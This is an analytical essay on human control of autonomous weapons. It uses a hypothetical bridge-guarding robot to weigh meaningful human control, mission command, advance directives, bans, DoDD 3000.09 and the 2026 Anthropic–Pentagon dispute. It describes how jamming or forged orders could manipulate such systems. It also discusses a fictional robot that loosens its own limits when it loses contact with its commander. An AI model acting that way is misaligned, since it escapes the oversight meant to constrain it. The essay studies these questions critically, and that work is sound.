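The column should cross at dawn, 6 a.m. The captain has set the robot's permission to fire to lapse 30 minutes after her last authenticated message, which arrives at 4:55, so the permission lapses at 5:25. If the chance of new orders is 30 percent an hour, a 30-minute limit is right for a captain who thinks an attack under obsolete orders does about five times as much harm as a valid attack does good.

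| Time | Event | What should lapse | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Jamming cuts the radio | Nothing yet | None |
| 5:10 | Friendly positions are ten minutes old | Firing first at anyone because the map shows no friends there | Saboteurs can get closer |
| 5:25 | Half an hour has passed since the captain's last message | All use of the weapon | The robot can only watch, warn and get in the way |
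| 5:30 | A ceasefire begins, but the message does not arrive | Nothing more | None, because the weapon is already locked |
| 5:45 | An order to move to the ford fails the check | Taking on any new task until a valid order arrives | The robot may guard a crossing the column will not use |

By 5:10, a scout last reported 900 metres away could have walked to the bridge, so the absence of friendly forces on the robot's map is no longer evidence that someone approaching the bridge is hostile. The robot may still fire at people who attack if it has other evidence that they are hostile.

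The lock at 5:25 creates the greatest risk. An enemy who learns of the time limit can disarm the robot by jamming it for half an hour and then walk up to the bridge with explosives. The captain could reduce that risk by posting two soldiers nearby with a field telephone, which uses a cable that radio jamming doesn't affect. With soldiers there, she might also let the robot keep returning fire, because their lives could depend on it.

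Five minutes later, a ceasefire has begun, and the lock prevents a worse outcome. The only sign of the ceasefire at the bridge may be that the guns have stopped firing, which also happens when crews run out of shells. A robot whose permission never expired could kill people after the fighting had officially stopped, and the other side might take this for a deliberate breach. If the captain knew that talks were under way, she could have set the permission to expire at the earliest time a ceasefire might start.

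The order at 5:45 may well be genuine, since shelling has been heavy along the column's route. But leaving would expose the bridge, and a forged order would be an easy way for an enemy to make the robot leave. So the robot stays where it is and asks for the order to be repeated.

At 5:50 six people with rifles approach the robot from the far bank. Its weapon is locked, but it can shine a light, ask for the password over a loudspeaker and park across the roadway. This will probably just annoy them if they are the scouts, but if they are saboteurs, the captain may lose the bridge. She accepted that risk when she set the limit at half an hour.

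## How much judgement to delegate

Before the robot left, the captain authorised it to judge for itself whether people near the bridge were hostile, but only until half an hour after her last message. Another commander might keep every decision to fire for herself, or give the robot more freedom once the radio failed. Some governments and campaigners would forbid it to fire at people at all.

### A person behind every shot

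One position is that a person must decide on each use of force. On this view, killing someone requires a judgement about that particular person at that moment. People can also notice things that nobody built a machine to look for, and a court can punish a person but not a robot.

The best-known term in this debate, "meaningful human control", is usually defined more loosely. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the term, list four elements that its definitions tend to share. Operators must understand the weapon and the situation. They must also have the means and time to intervene. Developers must test the weapon until it behaves predictably, and somebody must be accountable at every stage from design to retirement.

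The captain has much less control if she can only intervene to stop the robot firing than if it must wait for her approval. When communications are jammed, a robot that needs her approval can't fire, but one that fires unless she objects still can.

Hepworth and colleagues object that constant supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can attack, and that it slows the machine to human speed. They also find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them so tightly. That objection is weak, because a robot that drives, searches and tracks on its own but needs human approval before it fires is still very useful. The objection about speed is strong when a crew has ten seconds to stop a missile, but not at the bridge, where six people on foot take minutes to arrive.

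The objection about the communications link is the hardest to answer in a contested environment. Supporters of human control can reply that a weapon should not fire when nobody can approve the shot. This is consistent, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop the weapon from firing, which leaves the people it was protecting without that protection.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk in advance, and the machine chooses how to act within them, much as a lieutenant does under mission command. They argue that armies already assign responsibility this way, since commanders answer for their subordinates without approving every shot. In their view, a chain of human responsibility always exists because somebody always decides to deploy the machine.

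They then ask which principles of mission command a machine can meet and compare their answers with those R. J. Bunker gave in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
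| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Trust stays at "no" because a machine cannot trust a commander, even if she has confidence in it. "Disciplined initiative" means acting on one's own judgement within the commander's intent. The "yes" for risk is generous because a machine can calculate a risk but has nothing to lose by accepting it.

The four upgraded answers rest largely on the fictional robot ambulance described earlier, which illustrates what a "yes" would look like but is not evidence that any robot qualifies for one. Even the human company commanders tested by Shattuck and Woods matched their superiors' intent only about half the time at best.

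The end of the story also raises a problem. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent to the journey. The robot has to notify its commander of any detour that adds 5 percent or more. It sends a message, learns that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. Partway round, the message gets through and the commander approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate, and for a wounded soldier who needs surgery it probably is. But the robot gave itself more freedom because it had lost its link. If an armed robot followed the same rule, an enemy could loosen the limits on its weapon by jamming the radio. The captain at the bridge chose the opposite rule, and both choices can be right, because a late ambulance and a mistaken shot do very different kinds of harm. A commander therefore needs to say, for each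 limit, whether the robot may exceed it when it cannot reach her. For example, she could let it exceed the limit on delay but not the limit on firing.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for the robot's mistakes than for a lieutenant's. An investigator can question a lieutenant who misreads the captain's intent and shoots the scouts, and a court can punish him. If the robot shoots them, all the blame falls on the people who designed, tested and deployed it. Hepworth and colleagues would assess accountability across the whole military unit, but when ten people have each contributed a little to a death, perhaps none of them has done enough wrong to be punished.

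### Directives written before deployment

Kate Devitt (2023), of the Australian organisation Trusted Autonomous Systems, had already used the term "meaningful human command" for a different idea. She based it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would use an "advance control directive" to authorise a machine's future actions while they still had time to think.

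People cannot follow a swarm of machines that all act at once or software that reacts in milliseconds, and they lose concentration when an undersea vehicle does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders work through the machine's decisions before deployment, in simulations slowed down or sped up to suit human attention. They would sign the directive only once they were confident that the machine could identify legitimate targets and that people would be accountable for its use.

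The comparison with medicine is helpful but incomplete. A patient consents to risks to her own body, whereas a commander authorises harm to other people who have not consented. A doctor also usually reads the patient's directive and can see if it was written for a different situation, which an autonomous system would have to recognise on its own.

It is unclear whether consent given in advance can cover circumstances that nobody foresaw. Under Devitt's own account of moral responsibility, people are not to blame for results they could not have foreseen. A directive that authorised force in every situation would therefore permit the machine to use force in cases for which the directive's author might not be responsible. One reply is that a commander can foresee that surprises will occur, even if she cannot foresee which ones, and can answer for how she prepared for them. She could write that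 the robot must hold fire in any situation the directive does not describe.

That clause works only if the robot recognises such a situation. Suppose the captain has rehearsed the arrival of scouts and of saboteurs, but not of scouts bringing back prisoners in enemy uniform. If her directive covers 98 percent of missions, about four in every 200 will fall outside it. If the robot recognises three of these as unfamiliar, it will act in the fourth on a permission that nobody meant to give. More rehearsal makes such cases rarer, but it also makes commanders more confident, which may make them more willing to approve a longer mission or a larger area.

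### Prohibiting some weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people. According to Devitt, it wants other autonomous weapons to be supervised effectively, with the ability to intervene and switch them off in time. It argues that users struggle to anticipate and limit what autonomous weapons will do, and that losing human judgement raises ethical as well as legal concerns.

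Two arguments support a ban. The first is that machines cannot yet make the necessary judgements reliably. The second is that a decision to kill a person must belong to somebody who understands what it means to kill. The US senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar point when she told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". More reliable machines would weaken the first argument but would not answer the second.

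One objection is that soldiers already kill people they never see, for instance with artillery. Supporters of a ban can reply that someone chose that target at that time, while the designers of an autonomous weapon choose only a description that strangers may match. This is a good reply, but the difference is smaller when a commander sends a weapon for ten minutes into an area she has just watched than when she sends it for a day.

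A ban limited to weapons that target people also would not have covered the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because its software reportedly searched for propane tanks. The Red Cross's demand for timely intervention would have covered it, because nobody could have called the drone back.

States discuss these proposals in a UN group of government experts, which works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Hepworth and colleagues, citing a 2025 UN document, report that the group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governments can agree on the word "appropriate" because each can decide what it means, so two that had signed the same sentence could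 still disagree about whether the robot at the bridge may fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban.

### If machines make fewer mistakes

Others argue that machines should decide because they may misidentify targets less often than frightened, tired soldiers, in which case requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. A lower error rate supports this conclusion only if people and machines faced the same conditions. In the invented figures below, commanders send machines to the easy places and soldiers to the hard ones.

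| Conditions | Errors by crews | Errors by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, working radio | 2 in 200 (1%) | 18 in 900 (2%) |
| Poor view, jamming | 80 in 800 (10%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |
| All contacts | 82 in 1,000 (8.2%) | 38 in 1,000 (3.8%) |

The machines are twice as likely as the crews to be wrong in either setting, even though their overall error rate is less than half the crews'. Handing them the crews' work would therefore double the number of mistakes made in it.

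Comparing total errors is also fair only if shooting a friend is as bad as missing an enemy. Suppose crews and machines now judge identical contacts. The machines shoot 12 friends and let 18 enemies past, while the crews shoot 4 friends and let 36 enemies past. The machines make 30 errors against the crews' 40, but the crews do better if shooting a friend is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing an enemy.

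The number of mistakes depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. If crews make 1,000 decisions and are wrong in 2 percent, they make 20 mistakes. Machines that are wrong half as often but make 10,000 decisions, because they are cheap and can operate continuously, make 100. But if crews would otherwise have made all 10,000 decisions, they would have made 200 mistakes. The fair comparison is therefore the total harm done in achieving the same military result, which depends on whether machines replace human decisions or add to them.

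Nobody has published that comparison for combat, partly because investigations start from shots that went wrong, as they did with Patriot. Even if the comparison clearly favoured machines, it would not show that they should decide alone. An army could let software that is good at recognising friendly forces block a shot but not order one. This would prevent some friendly fire, although a false match could protect an enemy. Recognising a target is only part of the decision, because a robot that correctly identified saboteurs might still not detect that a ceasefire had begun.

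### What the American directive requires

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the new text had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less binding. A Pentagon official told campaigners that this change only followed the department's style guide.

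The directive is more specific about limits, requiring a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request more instructions. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against anyone commanders did not mean to attack, so it includes friendly fire without using the term. Developers must reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels". Under the directive, this does not mean eliminating all risk by never firing.

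The directive requires tests to give enough confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. This is much stricter than testing against a fixed script. Suppose an opposing team has five ways to deceive a robot, and only one works. If the team picks at random each time, it succeeds in about 20 of 100 trials. If it tries each method once and then repeats the one that works, it succeeds in 96. The directive sets no pass mark, but it requires officials to oversee how minimum standards for risk and reliability are set.

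Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before use. A substantial change in the software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review. In a war like Ukraine's, where countermeasures change constantly, officials would have to repeat reviews often or approve weapons in very broad terms.

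The senior review has wide exemptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack do not need it if they fire only at objects. Patriot, whose mistakes killed three people, seems to fit that description, though it would still have to pass the tests. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in an urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

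### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier governments had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon that has lost its communications link can hardly meet that definition, so the new directive will have to define control for that case. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public.

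A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the rewritten directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. That could help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would.

According to NOTUS, a Senate bill would require human judgement without saying what that involves, and would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports would supply some of the missing evidence on error rates. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. This would close a gap, because planning software can influence who gets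 shot, as the order to "clear the far bank" showed.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Companies that supply AI can also limit how it is used, and in 2026 Anthropic went to court over its limits. On 9 January, as part of the Pentagon's new AI strategy, Hegseth instructed officials to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

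Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, an order quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude's use in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".

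The government said in the June memorandum that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that troops depend on. It wants commanders, who answer to elected leaders, to decide how to use the technology within the law. Anthropic told the appeals court that letting the exclusion stand would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

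Developers and military buyers each have a reasonable point about who should set limits on a system's use. Troops could die if a developer switched off a system in the middle of a battle, but a contractual ban on a use does not itself disable the system. A developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails, so the buyer has reason to listen to its warnings. Yet a blanket contractual ban would cover even a drone hunting missile launchers in an empty desert, and voters cannot remove the company managers who insist on it.

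The courts have split because the government relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then asked that court to reconsider. The appeals court ruled on a procurement law, not on whether Claude or any other model is good enough to choose targets.

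"Any lawful use" also leaves most of the friendly-fire problem unsolved, because the laws of war do little to protect an army from its own weapons. A weapon could comply fully with those laws and still be likely to shoot the scouts at the bridge.
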